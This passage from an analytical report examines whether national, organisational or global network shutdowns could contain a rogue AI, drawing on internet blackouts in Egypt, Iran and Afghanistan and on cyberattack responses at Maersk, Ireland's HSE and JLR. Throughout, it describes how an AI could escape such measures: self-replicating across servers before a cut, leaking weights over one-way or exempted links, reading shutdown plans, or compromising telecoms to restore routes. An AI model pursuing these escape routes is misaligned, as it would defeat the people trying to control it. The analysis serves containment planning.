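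Speer then travelled around the country urging generals, party officials and factory managers to hold off. At the end of March he persuaded Hitler to put his ministry back in charge of carrying out the industrial demolitions. The ministry's instructions allowed managers to "paralyse" a plant by removing essential parts, which they could put back later. Most of the factories, power stations and waterworks covered by the order survived, although soldiers went on blowing up bridges.

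Much of the story of Speer's resistance comes from Speer, who was on trial for his life when he first told it in public. Other people had their own reasons to disobey. Factory owners wanted to keep their businesses, workers their jobs, and mayors their water and electricity. Explosives and fuel were also scarce, and Allied troops overran some areas before anyone could destroy anything. Still, carrying out the order required thousands of local people to wreck things they would depend on the following week, and many refused.

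They had less reason to obey than the soldiers at Huayuankou, who could believe their work might save the country, because by March 1945 demolition could no longer change the outcome of the war. Gouda is therefore a better warning for a government that orders a shutdown in a real emergency, since its own officials may be just as reluctant. Flooding had a good chance of saving Holland, but the town council still refused until it faced an ultimatum, because its own land would be flooded.

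### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Denying Napoleon's army food wore it down because an army must eat every day, wherever it is, and the men who starved on the road never fought again. A rogue AI doesn't need food or the roads and farms of any particular country. Unlike an army that has gone hungry for a week, a replica of the AI can restart after a week without power as capable as before.

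There is also no front line. The Dutch, Russian and Soviet governments could see roughly where the enemy was and give up some land to protect the rest. They had cities behind the water, recruits in the interior, factories beyond the Volga or allies abroad. People who shut down a whole country's power or networks have no such rear area at home, because the shutdown also affects their own hospitals and command posts. The AI may still have one if it has copies abroad, much as the Japanese in 1938 lost one route to Wuhan and used another.

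A rogue AI could also move faster than an army. Amsterdam had time to lose three days to a change of mind, and Chiang's soldiers had time to fail twice, because the approaching armies were still days away. In Palisade's copying test, an AI reached servers in three countries in under three hours. Secrecy would also be harder. Chiang's officials kept quiet so that the Japanese wouldn't hurry, and people planning a shutdown would have the same reason for secrecy if the AI could read the news or their messages. Hospitals and water companies would then get as little warning as the farmers of Henan did.

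A shutdown has some advantages over these military precedents. Opening a circuit breaker or withdrawing an internet route destroys nothing by itself, whereas the burning of Moscow could not be undone and returning the Yellow River to its course took nine years. A shutdown can also have a narrower target, because an invading army needs the same food as the population, while an AI needs processors that most households can live without for a while. Taking specialised chips out of service while leaving the rest of the grid on would resemble the removal of Soviet machinery in 1941, or the parts that German managers took out in 1945, more than a flood. This works only if the AI can't run on ordinary computers.

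## National internet shutdowns from Egypt in 2011 to Iran in 2026

Governments have recently had much more practice at cutting networks than at flooding farmland. In a national internet shutdown, a government orders telecoms companies to cut most or all internet access across a country, usually to stop protesters from organising or to keep news from getting out. Researchers abroad can detect a shutdown because network routes disappear and machines stop responding. Their measurements show how fast people can disconnect a country and how much stays connected afterwards.

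### Egypt, 2011

On the evening of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered a complete internet shutdown. About 23 million of the country's 80 million people used the internet. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed the shutdown from public records of BGP announcements.

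At 20:00 GMT, networks abroad could see 2,928 Egyptian prefixes. They lost 236 over the next two hours or so, then roughly 2,500 more within 20 minutes, starting at 22:12. By 23:30 only 176 remained. Service returned on 2 February, after more than five days, and most prefixes came back within half an hour. Other monitors counted somewhat differently, because it isn't always clear which addresses belong to a country. RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* followed 3,089 prefixes but recorded the same sudden drop and return.

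This was possible because Egypt had few connections to the outside world and the state controlled most of them. James Glanz of the New York Times said in PBS's *How Did Egypt's Government Halt Internet Access* that the state-owned Telecom Egypt controlled these links and that much of the traffic passed through one building in Cairo. That building housed the largest internet exchange point in North Africa or the Middle East. A handful of large providers, including the local arms of Vodafone and Etisalat, served most customers. Engineers could withdraw the routes in software without touching the cables. The fibre-optic links between Europe and Asia that cross Egypt appeared unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Egyptian Government Orders ISPs to Switch Off*.

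One provider, Noor Group, kept all 83 of its prefixes online for almost four more days. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank. Dainotti and colleagues report that many people speculated the government had spared Noor because of these customers. At 20:46 GMT on 31 January, all 83 prefixes disappeared almost simultaneously. In *Connectivity status for Egypt*, a thread on a mailing list for network operators, Marshall (2011) confirmed that Noor was down. Marshall added that Egypt's Arabic-script domain ending, its equivalent of .com, had been unavailable since 27 January because Egypt's telecoms regulator ran it.

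The cut had other gaps. Every Egyptian prefix that used IPv6, a newer internet addressing system that was little used at the time, stayed up, probably because nobody thought to cut them. Some of the state provider's own prefixes also remained visible through foreign carriers. On 1 February, Dainotti and colleagues sent test messages from Italy to addresses in some of these prefixes and got replies from at least three prefixes.

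### What the malware in Egypt did

Many Egyptian computers were already infected with malware when the shutdown began. Dainotti and colleagues could follow some of it through a "network telescope" at the University of California, San Diego. The telescope is a block of mostly unused internet addresses that makes up 1/256 of IPv4, the older and more common addressing system. Nobody has a good reason to send anything there, so most of what arrives comes from malware, attacks and badly configured equipment.

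Much of the Egyptian traffic seemed to come from Conficker, a worm that spreads by trying random addresses in search of Windows machines to infect. This traffic fell during the shutdown but never stopped. Some of it came from prefixes that were still online. The rest came from networks whose prefixes had gone offline but whose routers still had a path out, so their machines could send data abroad but not receive replies.

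The worm could not have infected foreign machines over such a one-way link, because it must exchange messages with a target before breaking in. A one-way link can still leak a file if someone abroad is waiting for it and the sender repeats enough of the data to make up for losses. To keep an AI's weights from leaving a country, operators would therefore have to block outgoing traffic as well as withdraw routes.

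Other infected machines seem to have belonged to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that take orders from a controller. On 31 January, thousands of machines around the world began a coordinated search for a particular internet service. Egyptian machines didn't take part while the country was offline, but they joined in soon after the routes returned, and this kind of traffic from Egypt rose well above its level before the shutdown. Dainotti and colleagues infer that the machines had lost contact with their controller and received their orders once they were back online. The timing fits that explanation, although they saw only the traffic that reached the telescope.

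A rogue AI could resemble either kind of malware. An agent in Egypt that sent its requests to a model hosted abroad would have stopped working, much as the botnet did. A replica with its own weights and processors could have kept running like the worm, and it would have had far more ways to act than the worm, which only tried random addresses. Nobody was trying to remove the botnet, and the shutdown interrupted it for more than five days without removing it from any machine.

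### Libya, 2011

Libya was even easier to disconnect. It had two undersea cables, both ending in Tripoli, and one state-owned network that dominated the market. On the nights of 18 and 19 February 2011, 12 of the country's 13 prefixes disappeared within a few minutes.

On the second night, the routes came back after about an hour, but Libyans stayed offline until morning. Dainotti and colleagues conclude that engineers had used the hour to set up packet filtering, in which routers stay connected but refuse to pass traffic. When Libya shut down the internet again on 3 March, it withdrew no routes. A few networks still sent a little traffic, and the government may have wanted to keep them online.

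Traffic from a foreign satellite provider's Libyan customers also collapsed on both February nights, although the provider's routes stayed up. The researchers suspect that the government jammed the signal. They put the March outage at nearly four days, while *Iran’s Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) describes a Libyan blackout of nearly six months that year. The civil war makes the later measurements hard to interpret.

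### Iran's move from withdrawing routes to discarding traffic

Iran made a similar change between 2019 and 2026. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, a near-complete shutdown lasted almost five days. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, found that providers went offline at very different times. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) calculated that the share of Iran's prefixes visible from abroad fell from 85.1 to 54.7 per cent. More than half were still visible at the lowest point, so providers must have been blocking traffic on many of them.

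By 2026, almost all of Iran's international traffic passed through a gateway run by the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. During that year's shutdowns, the gateway kept announcing most of Iran's routes, so networks abroad still had a path to Iran and could send data along it. Routers at the gateway discarded the data, and the senders received no reply.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested this from five cities outside Iran. In April 2026, about 97 per cent of the prefixes they tried gave no response. A lack of response from any one address proves little, because no machine may be using it, and the tests could not show exactly how the routers were discarding the traffic. But there is strong evidence of a single point of control, because the results were nearly the same from all five cities for 18 days, and when service returned on 26 May, about 430 prefixes became reachable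 from all of them within the same 18 hours.

A government that keeps its routes up can choose who stays online. If Iran had withdrawn its IPv4 routes, as Egypt did, the whole country would have become unreachable, according to *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026). By discarding traffic instead, the authorities could let approved users through and block everyone else, which also made a long shutdown less damaging to them.

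Even with the gateway, Iran took over two hours to cut traffic on 8 January 2026, during another wave of protests. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, report that the authorities also cut the country's domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards of privileged users. IODA cites the monitoring group Project Ainita's judgement that this looked rushed, because the domestic network and the special SIM cards had kept working during a shutdown in 2025. Access to approved services began to return on 18 January.

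### The 86-day shutdown

Iran went offline again after the United States and Israel began air strikes on 28 February. The scanning company Censys could detect about 935,000 Iranian machines from abroad before the January shutdown, but only 10,000 to 11,000, or about 1 per cent, in late March and early April. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka put the length of the shutdown at 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May.

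Other monitors date the start to 28 February. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, saw most traffic to Iran stop at 07:06 UTC that day and some of the rest stop at 11:47. Aceto and colleagues cite the monitoring group NetBlocks, which put connectivity at 4 per cent of its usual level that day and about 1 per cent a day later. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) also starts its account of the shutdown on 28 February.

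Censys counts machines that answer its scans and publishes the results once a day. Its data show a partial drop on 28 February, when about four times as many machines as usual stopped responding. By the next day, 99 per cent of the machines on its list had stopped. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka interpret this as partial enforcement followed by the full shutdown. Part of the difference between the two days may be a delay in the data, since a daily scan can list a machine as active if it checked the machine before the cut. *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*, in New Lines Magazine, reports that the shutdown lasted 88 days, which counts both 28 February and 26 May. It calls this the longest shutdown in any country, but Libya's six months would be about twice as long.

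This time the domestic network kept running. Iran had spent more than a decade building it so that government and other important services could work without the global internet. It used internal addresses that machines abroad can't reach. According to Madory, it offered most Iranians a "degraded domestic intranet". Researchers abroad could not measure how well it worked, because their tests could not get past the border.

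### Who stayed connected in Iran

About two weeks into the shutdown, traffic to Iran was below 1 per cent of its normal level, and it grew over the following weeks as the government approved more users. Officials and state media figures had unrestricted "white SIM cards", and phone companies sold "Pro Internet" plans to a limited group of customers. Some approved users shared their access with others, which the authorities tried to stop. An AI on the domestic network could have tried to reach the global internet through the same shared access.

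Many of the machines that stayed visible to Censys belonged to hosting companies, the core of the mobile phone system, the state's main networks and the gateway itself. Others had never depended on the gateway. The cloud company ArvanCloud stayed reachable because outsiders connect to it mostly through sites abroad. An Iranian video company kept 5 of its 15 address prefixes online through a delivery network based in Britain. The gateway could not block those addresses without disrupting service for the delivery network's other customers.

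Satellite links also bypassed the gateway. Starlink had operated in Iran without a licence for more than three years, and activists had smuggled in terminals. In January 2026 the government was jamming the service in some cities, but Madory doesn't suggest that the jamming blocked it everywhere.

It was hard even to tell how well the shutdown was working. Between early April and mid-May, the number of Iranian machines that Censys could see rose sevenfold, which looked like a partial recovery. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to gateway equipment sending fake replies, some on behalf of addresses that no single machine can use. IPinfo (2026), a company that sells data about internet addresses, lists academic institutions among the networks that stayed connected, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found almost no real university machines online at the lowest point and attribute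 most of the apparent ones to the fake replies. People using a shutdown to contain an AI could also mistake fake replies for real machines and conclude that the cut was failing or that service had returned.

### Afghanistan, 2025

Afghanistan's Taliban government had no comparable system for letting some people stay online. In September 2025 it cut fibre-optic internet in several provinces to "prevent vice", and at about 5 p.m. on 29 September it extended the ban to the whole country. The provincial bans had left mobile service working in most places. The national ban also stopped mobile data, phone calls and text messages, because the phone networks depended on the fibre.

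Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, recorded the cut for the network company Cloudflare. The number of Afghan address blocks visible from abroad fell from 604 to 197 in 20 minutes and kept falling for another 90 minutes. Traffic from Kabul lasted about half an hour longer than from other regions. At the end of that day, small wireless providers and one larger provider were still announcing eight address blocks through companies in Pakistan and the United States.

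Some people got messages out through Starlink, and others drove to the border with Pakistan to find a signal. The government reversed the order after 48 hours. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the company Kentik, said that fewer than ten providers would have had to reconnect the country by hand (Whiteman, 2025, *A two-day internet blackout shows even the Taliban can’t turn back time*).

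The shutdown also disrupted the government that ordered it. UNAMA's *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the United Nations mission based on 111 interviews, says police used high-frequency radios and sent messengers on motorcycles. The mission's staff could communicate only slightly better. In UN News' *Taliban internet blackout leaves Afghans in limbo while needs surge* (2025), the top UN official in the country spoke from Kabul over a patchy satellite link. A government looking for copies of an AI under these conditions would struggle to tell its technicians where to go.

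### How fast the cuts were, and how complete

The table compares five of these shutdowns. Some monitors counted routes and others counted machines, so the figures for what stayed online are only roughly comparable.

| Shutdown | Time taken to cut | What monitors abroad could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | 20 minutes for most routes | 6% of prefixes about an hour later |
| Libya, February 2011 | A few minutes | 1 of 13 prefixes |
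| Afghanistan, September 2025 | 20 minutes for two-thirds of address blocks, about two hours for most of the rest | 1% of address blocks at the end of the day |
| Iran, January 2026 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 2% of machines at the lowest point |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Under 5 hours for nearly all traffic | 1% of machines for about two weeks |

A government that controls its country's few links abroad can evidently cut most of them in minutes or hours. Countries with many independent links would probably take longer. The times in the table start when the connections began to fail, so they leave out how long officials spent noticing a problem, agreeing on a response and contacting the companies. Cutting routes faster would have saved very little of the eight weeks between OpenAI's first warnings and the end of its test.

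Twenty minutes is less than the roughly 54 minutes Palisade's agents needed for each hop between servers. Iran's January cut took 2 hours 15 minutes. In that time, if an AI tried to copy itself every 50 minutes and matched Opus 4.6's success rate, the number of copies would grow about fivefold. Even a slower AI would need to get only one copy abroad before the cut to escape it.

A small leak could defeat a shutdown meant to contain an AI, while a censor can accept one because a few people with satellite dishes can't keep a whole population informed. A single exempted connection of 100 megabits per second could carry a one-terabyte model out of the country in less than a day, and Iran's shutdown lasted almost three months. Accidents could also give an AI time to escape. On 12 March, service returned for about 40 minutes during a routing fault at a major Iranian provider. The same kind of connection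 could carry a 15-gigabyte model out in 20 minutes.

These governments wanted to keep people from communicating, not to stop an opponent that was already running on machines inside the country. They could leave computers running as long as most people couldn't use them to reach the outside world. Iran's domestic network would have given an AI many connected machines to spread across while international connections were closed. Egypt may have had the same weakness. Mohamed (2011), an engineer, wrote on a network operators' mailing list that domestic routing connections stayed up throughout the shutdown, though this is one person's account.

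Iran's January shutdown and the Afghan one came closer to what containment would require, because both also cut communications within the country. Researchers did not measure how many machines could still reach one another, but those in the same building or data centre probably could. The engineers who carried out the orders had full control of their routers. An AI that had broken into the telecoms companies, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, might be able to block the order or quietly restore a route.

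## Organisations that disconnected themselves to stop an intruder

Universities, companies and a national health service have disconnected their own networks to stop hackers or hostile software. This is closer to what people would be trying to do with a rogue AI than the shutdowns in Egypt and Iran, which were meant to stop people from communicating. Most of these organisations disconnected within hours of noticing a problem, but that was often too late to prevent most of the damage, and restoring services usually took weeks or months.

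### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. The internet linked about 60,000 machines, mostly at universities and government laboratories. The worm destroyed no files, but many copies could accumulate on one machine and slow it severely. GAO (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites press reports of 6,000 infected computers. That number was extrapolated from a guess at MIT that the worm had reached a tenth of the university's machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users elsewhere estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

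The worm got in through a flaw in Sendmail, a program that delivers email, and another in Finger, which answered queries about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords. Many sites noticed the email route first and shut off their mail or left the network. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) includes a chronology of these decisions. The worm attacked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at 1:05 a.m. Eastern time on 3 November, and the laboratory disconnected at 4:48. Officials closed the links between the main research network and MILNET, the military's unclassified network, at 11:30 a.m., when the worm had been on MILNET for almost 12 hours.

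Programmers at Berkeley posted the first repair for Sendmail at 5:58 a.m., about an hour after Livermore disconnected. Livermore's staff kept in touch with Berkeley by phone, installed a repair on one computer and reconnected it as a test. The worm still had other ways in and infected the computer again. The laboratory rejoined the network at noon the next day, after about 31 hours offline.

An anonymous message sent from Harvard at 3:34 a.m. could have helped, because it explained how to block the worm, including its route through Finger. Berkeley did not publish a repair for that flaw until almost 19 hours later. But a computer that forwarded mail between networks held up the message. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) blames such delays on sites that shut down their mail programs. According to its chronology, the message took about 26 hours to reach MIT, though the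 time stamps it reproduces add up to about 50. Staff at MIT's Media Lab saw the problem that night, when they announced that they would refuse all outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

Eichin and Rochlis call cutting off mail a serious mistake. The worm could still spread inside an isolated site by other routes, while fixes could not reach it. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, and they did much of the work of analysing the worm. Eric Allman, who wrote Sendmail, also says in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that disconnecting slowed the recovery because it broke the main channel of communication.

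Eichin, Rochlis and Allman were experts who could use a connection to help find a cure. A site with nobody able to analyse the worm gave up less by disconnecting, and GAO judged that disconnecting was effective in the short run. The worm was also mild. Most sites removed it within two days, and estimates of the total loss, mainly staff time, ran from $100,000 to $10 million. Experts told GAO that small changes to the program would have let it erase files, and a day without email would have been worth it to keep out a worm like that.

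### Maersk, 2017

NotPetya, the malware that hit the Danish shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017, erased data. It arrived in an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread by itself. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. Andy Powell, Maersk's head of information security, said the malware crippled the network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

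Staff could not unplug machines that fast. Andy Greenberg's reconstruction for Wired, which the security company ISSP reposted, describes employees running down corridors within half an hour, shouting to colleagues to turn off their computers. Some jumped over key-card gates that the malware had disabled. Staff took more than two hours to disconnect the whole global network, and most of the damage was done well before they finished. Unplugging may have saved some machines, but nobody has published a count.

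Maersk's desk phones stopped working too, and staff turned to WhatsApp and personal email accounts. To rebuild the network, they needed the directory that controls who can log in to what. Maersk kept copies of it on servers around the world, and by Greenberg's account NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. The link from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to Britain by plane. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that this story doesn't come from an official forensic report. Powell later advised keeping backups offline, even in very large networks.

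Restoring the directory took nine days, which Powell called "not good enough". Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in about ten days. Its ships kept sailing, but Fortune (2017) cites a report that the attack hit 17 of its container terminals. Maersk estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million. Customers had to reroute cargo, and the head of a trucking association told Greenberg that American hauliers alone had lost tens of millions of dollars and were never reimbursed.

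### The Irish health service, 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health care. In 2021 it had more than 70,000 computers and other devices at about 4,000 sites, on a network with few internal barriers. Criminals got into one of those computers on 18 March, when an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. They spent eight weeks inside before releasing ransomware, software that scrambles files so the attacker can demand money to restore them.

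PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review, lists the warnings that Ireland's health service, the HSE, missed. The HSE's antivirus software detected the attackers' tools on 31 March but was set to monitor rather than block them. On 12 May, Beaumont Hospital in Dublin reported suspicious activity from HSE servers. The HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source.

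The criminals released the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May. The first hospitals reported trouble at 2:50, and at 5:10 technical staff decided to cut all connections within the national health network and to the outside world. By 10 a.m. the HSE was switching off all its systems. This locked the attackers out, but managers estimated that the ransomware had already encrypted 80 per cent of the HSE's systems. The attackers had also copied patients' data.

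The shutdown cut off working systems as well as damaged ones. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) describes some hospitals whose own computers were generally unharmed. Their main problem was that the HSE had removed their access to national systems.

On the first morning, 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Emergency care and ambulances continued. Hospitals could still take X-rays but could not call up old ones or share new ones across the network. Laboratory staff worked from handwritten forms, which were slower and made mistakes more likely. All five public radiotherapy centres stopped treatment for days. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* says that private hospitals were very important during the attack and its aftermath. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During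 Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of patient harm, cites five Irish cancer patients whose interrupted treatment put them at risk of rapid tumour regrowth.

Nobody knows the total harm to patients. The pandemic was also causing cancelled appointments at the time, and the Comptroller and Auditor General found it difficult to separate the two causes. Some records from those months are also permanently lost.

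Six days after the attack, the criminals posted a key that unscrambled the files, although the HSE had paid nothing. Even with the key, recovery was slow:

| Time after the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% |

The HSE still had 12 of its 1,087 applications to restore on 21 September, 130 days after the attack. Technicians had to run the decryption software on each device and check that the attackers had left nothing behind. Hospitals where investigators found traces of the attackers reconnected in three stages. They first ran their internal systems without the internet, then used a few approved connections, and finally returned to normal. OpenAI restarted much more quickly in July 2026, which let its agents out again.

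The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, excluding staff time and the costs of independently run hospitals. The HSE also expected to spend almost €657 million over seven years on better security, much of it overdue before the attack. Taxpayers paid the bills, and staff already exhausted by the pandemic did the extra work. *A resilient workforce* concludes that their efforts made up for the health system's lack of resilience.

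Beaumont and Ireland's Department of Health suffered much less in the same attack because both noticed the intruders before the ransomware ran. Beaumont reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall, while the department installed software that blocked most of the encryption. The department then took some of its services offline to check them, and had email back within six days. Beaumont estimated its extra costs at €512,000, and the department spent a little under €1 million. The national shutdown still affected Beaumont despite its early action, and the radiotherapy centre on its campus closed with the others.

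### Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, 2025

In April 2025, hackers attacked two large British retailers within days of each other. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer (M&S), told a parliamentary committee in July that the intruders had got in on 17 April by impersonating someone. M&S found out on 19 April, took some of its processes offline, and stopped taking orders through its website and app on 25 April. According to press reports, the attackers had encrypted some of its servers.

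M&S's shops stayed open, but staff had to manage food stocks by hand, which left gaps on the shelves and increased waste. The company resumed some online orders on 10 June, after 46 days, and let customers collect online orders from shops again in August. In May it estimated that the attack would reduce its annual operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and savings. Its insurers later paid it £100 million.

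The Co-op, a customer-owned grocer and funeral company, announced on 30 April that it had shut down parts of its computer systems. Its shops stayed open, but the shutdown disrupted deliveries and emptied many shelves. The shortages were hardest on people living on Scottish islands with few other shops, and the company sent extra deliveries to its stores there. Some of its funeral homes went back to working on paper. In mid-May, the Co-op began restoring its normal ordering from suppliers. It later reported £206 million in lost sales and expected to lose about £120 million of profit over the year.

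People claiming to be the hackers told the BBC that they had been about to release ransomware when the Co-op "yanked their own plug". Their account is the main evidence that the Co-op's early disconnection spared it something worse. That is plausible, because a company with intact servers has much less to rebuild. They were also admitting that the shutdown had stopped them, which makes their account more credible, although hackers have reasons to exaggerate what they could have done.

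The difference in cost is weaker evidence. The companies have similar annual sales, about £14 billion for M&S and £11 billion for the Co-op, but M&S sells far more online than the Co-op, a grocer with thousands of small shops. Losing its website for 46 days was probably a large part of the damage to M&S. The Co-op also had a warning, because M&S had announced on 22 April that it had been attacked. M&S had taken systems offline too, so this isn't a comparison between a company that disconnected and one that didn't.

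The Co-op did not act within hours either. The hackers showed the BBC a message they had sent to its head of cyber security on 25 April, five days before the company announced the shutdown. The shutdown came before any encryption, but by then the hackers had copied the personal details of all 6.5 million members. Disconnecting could not undo that, just as it could not recall an AI's weights once they had been copied elsewhere.

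Beaumont and the HSE are a better pair for judging early action, since they faced the same attackers in the same week on connected networks. But they differed in size and in how closely they watched their systems, so comparing them doesn't show how much timing alone mattered. Together, the two comparisons support acting before an intruder does its damage, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm an hour's delay causes.

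### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) disconnected quickly but still suffered the largest loss of these cases. JLR detected an attack on 31 August 2025 and by 2 September had announced that it was shutting down its systems to limit the damage. Its factories, which normally made about 1,000 cars a day, stopped. They began reopening in stages on 8 October, more than five weeks later, and returned to normal output by mid-November.

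JLR's public statements did not say how far the intruders had got, so outsiders can't tell whether a narrower shutdown would have been enough. Besides stopping the assembly lines, the shutdown made it hard for JLR to pay suppliers, distribute spare parts and register cars it had already built. JLR had to restore the systems for these tasks before it could restart production.

JLR reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack and a quarterly loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit a year earlier. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and caused losses at more than 5,000 organisations. It expected JLR to bear over half of the cost. Much of the rest fell on suppliers whose own computers still worked, and some of them laid off workers. The government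 offered to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to JLR so that the company could support its supply chain.

### Recovering without a network

The table compares how long each organisation took to disconnect with how long it took to recover. The recovery times measure different things, such as a laboratory rejoining a network or a carmaker resuming production, and resuming production can take much longer than reconnecting.

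| Organisation | From first sign of trouble to disconnecting | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 1988 | Under 4 hours | 31 hours offline |
| Maersk, 2017 | Over 2 hours | About 10 days to reinstall its computers |
| HSE, 2021 | 2 hours 20 minutes to the decision, about 7 hours until systems were going off | 130 days to restore 99% of applications |
| M&S, 2025 | 6 days until online orders stopped | 46 days until some resumed |
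| Co-op, 2025 | Up to 5 days | About 2 weeks until supplier ordering began to recover |
| JLR, 2025 | 2 days or less | Over 5 weeks until production began to restart |

An organisation can quickly disconnect every machine with one decision, but before reconnecting it has to check that each system is clean, starting with those that other systems depend on. The HSE had no existing list of its most important systems, so its staff had to draw one up during the emergency. Columbia SIPA's *NotPetya* (2022) recommends dividing a network into separate sections in advance, which would let an organisation cut off one part and keep the rest running.

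Responders also lost the tools they needed to organise the recovery. The HSE's email and networked phones went down with everything else, so staff used mobiles, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. The HSE took five days to let them use personal email for the crisis. Channels that still work may not be private. The Co-op told employees to keep their cameras on in online meetings and check who was attending, in case the hackers had joined. An AI inside a company's messaging system could likewise read the plan for removing it.

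All of these organisations could get help from a society that was still running. The HSE could still use mobile networks, the army and private hospitals, and Maersk could still use commercial flights and WhatsApp. Co-op customers who found empty shelves could often shop somewhere else. If a whole country disconnected to stop an AI, its technicians would have to check far more machines than the HSE did, with much less outside help.

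## Whether the global internet could be shut down

An AI with copies in several countries could survive a shutdown in any one of them. To stop those copies from communicating and spreading, people would have to shut down the internet everywhere, which nobody has done. Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues (2017), in *Internet Kill Switches Demystified*, noted that governments had disconnected only their own countries. The later shutdowns in Iran and Afghanistan were also limited to those countries.

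Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global kill switch almost impossible, told Vox that when people discuss AI disasters, they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines what the US government could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened an imminent catastrophe. The government could try to make the largest networks withdraw their routes, stop the servers at the top of DNS, disconnect the equipment and cables that join networks together, or do all three at once.

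### Making the largest networks withdraw their routes

Egypt disappeared from the internet in 2011 when its providers withdrew the routes to their addresses. To do the same worldwide, a government would start with the "Tier 1" networks, the backbone companies that own lines in many countries and carry one another's traffic without charge. Together they can reach every address on the internet. If they all withdrew every route at once, Vermeer expects that almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The withdrawals would spread within minutes.

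Getting the companies to do this would be much harder. There is no official list of Tier 1 networks, though public rankings show how many other networks depend on each provider. Vermeer thinks most Tier 1 networks are outside the United States. If the US government could compel only American companies, it might disconnect the United States but leave the rest of the world online. An AI with copies in both places could then keep spreading in both.

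Engineers elsewhere might also mistake the shutdown for a fault and undo it. Monitoring systems would detect a disturbance this large and probably start reversing it or filtering it out automatically, as they do with serious faults. To prevent that, someone would have to tell network operators around the world that the shutdown was deliberate, and an AI reading their messages would find out too.

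Even if every Tier 1 network cooperated, smaller networks with direct links could keep exchanging traffic. A complete shutdown would require every network to withdraw its routes. Vermeer puts the number of networks at about 200,000, although far fewer actively announce routes.

This method works only if the AI can't build fast routes through the smaller networks. Vermeer suspects that a very capable AI could. It might not even need to control any routers, because its copies could pass data along a chain if each could still reach the next.

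A government might look for a way to shut down the internet that involved fewer organisations. Networks using BGP mostly trust each other's route announcements, but engineers have added certificates that show which network may announce a block of addresses. Five regional registries run the top level of this certificate system. Another system, BGPsec, requires each network to sign the announcements it passes on. Rothenberger and colleagues concluded that someone who controlled the right keys could make a whole country's routes look invalid, so that other networks would ignore them.

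They assumed that every network used BGPsec and could not fall back on ordinary BGP, which was far from true. In 2017 only about 6 per cent of IPv4 prefixes had a record showing who could announce them. That share has since grown, but networks have been slower to adopt BGPsec. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of networks in a routing-security initiative, in which only 15 per cent had even reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec.

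Operators could also reverse this kind of shutdown fairly quickly. Rothenberger and colleagues estimated that recovering from a compromised routing key would take up to 48 hours. That would leave very little time to find copies of an AI across the world, given that Ireland's health service needed 130 days to restore nearly all its applications after a cyberattack in 2021.

### Stopping the DNS root servers

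Vermeer thinks DNS might be an easier target, because few organisations run the top of it. To find www.example.org, a computer called a resolver asks a root server where to find the servers for .org, then asks one of those about example.org. Twelve organisations run the 13 named root servers, which are lettered A to M. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

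According to the *DNS root server FAQ* from Netnod, the Swedish operator, NASA and two parts of the US military each run one of the 13 root server letters, so the US government could switch off three itself. The other American operators are companies, universities and non-profits. In their joint *FAQ*, the 12 operators commit to serving all users and staying neutral between states, and warn that they may politely decline or ignore requests to block a country. A US shutdown order would test that commitment among the American operators and would have no obvious force in the other three countries where operators are based.

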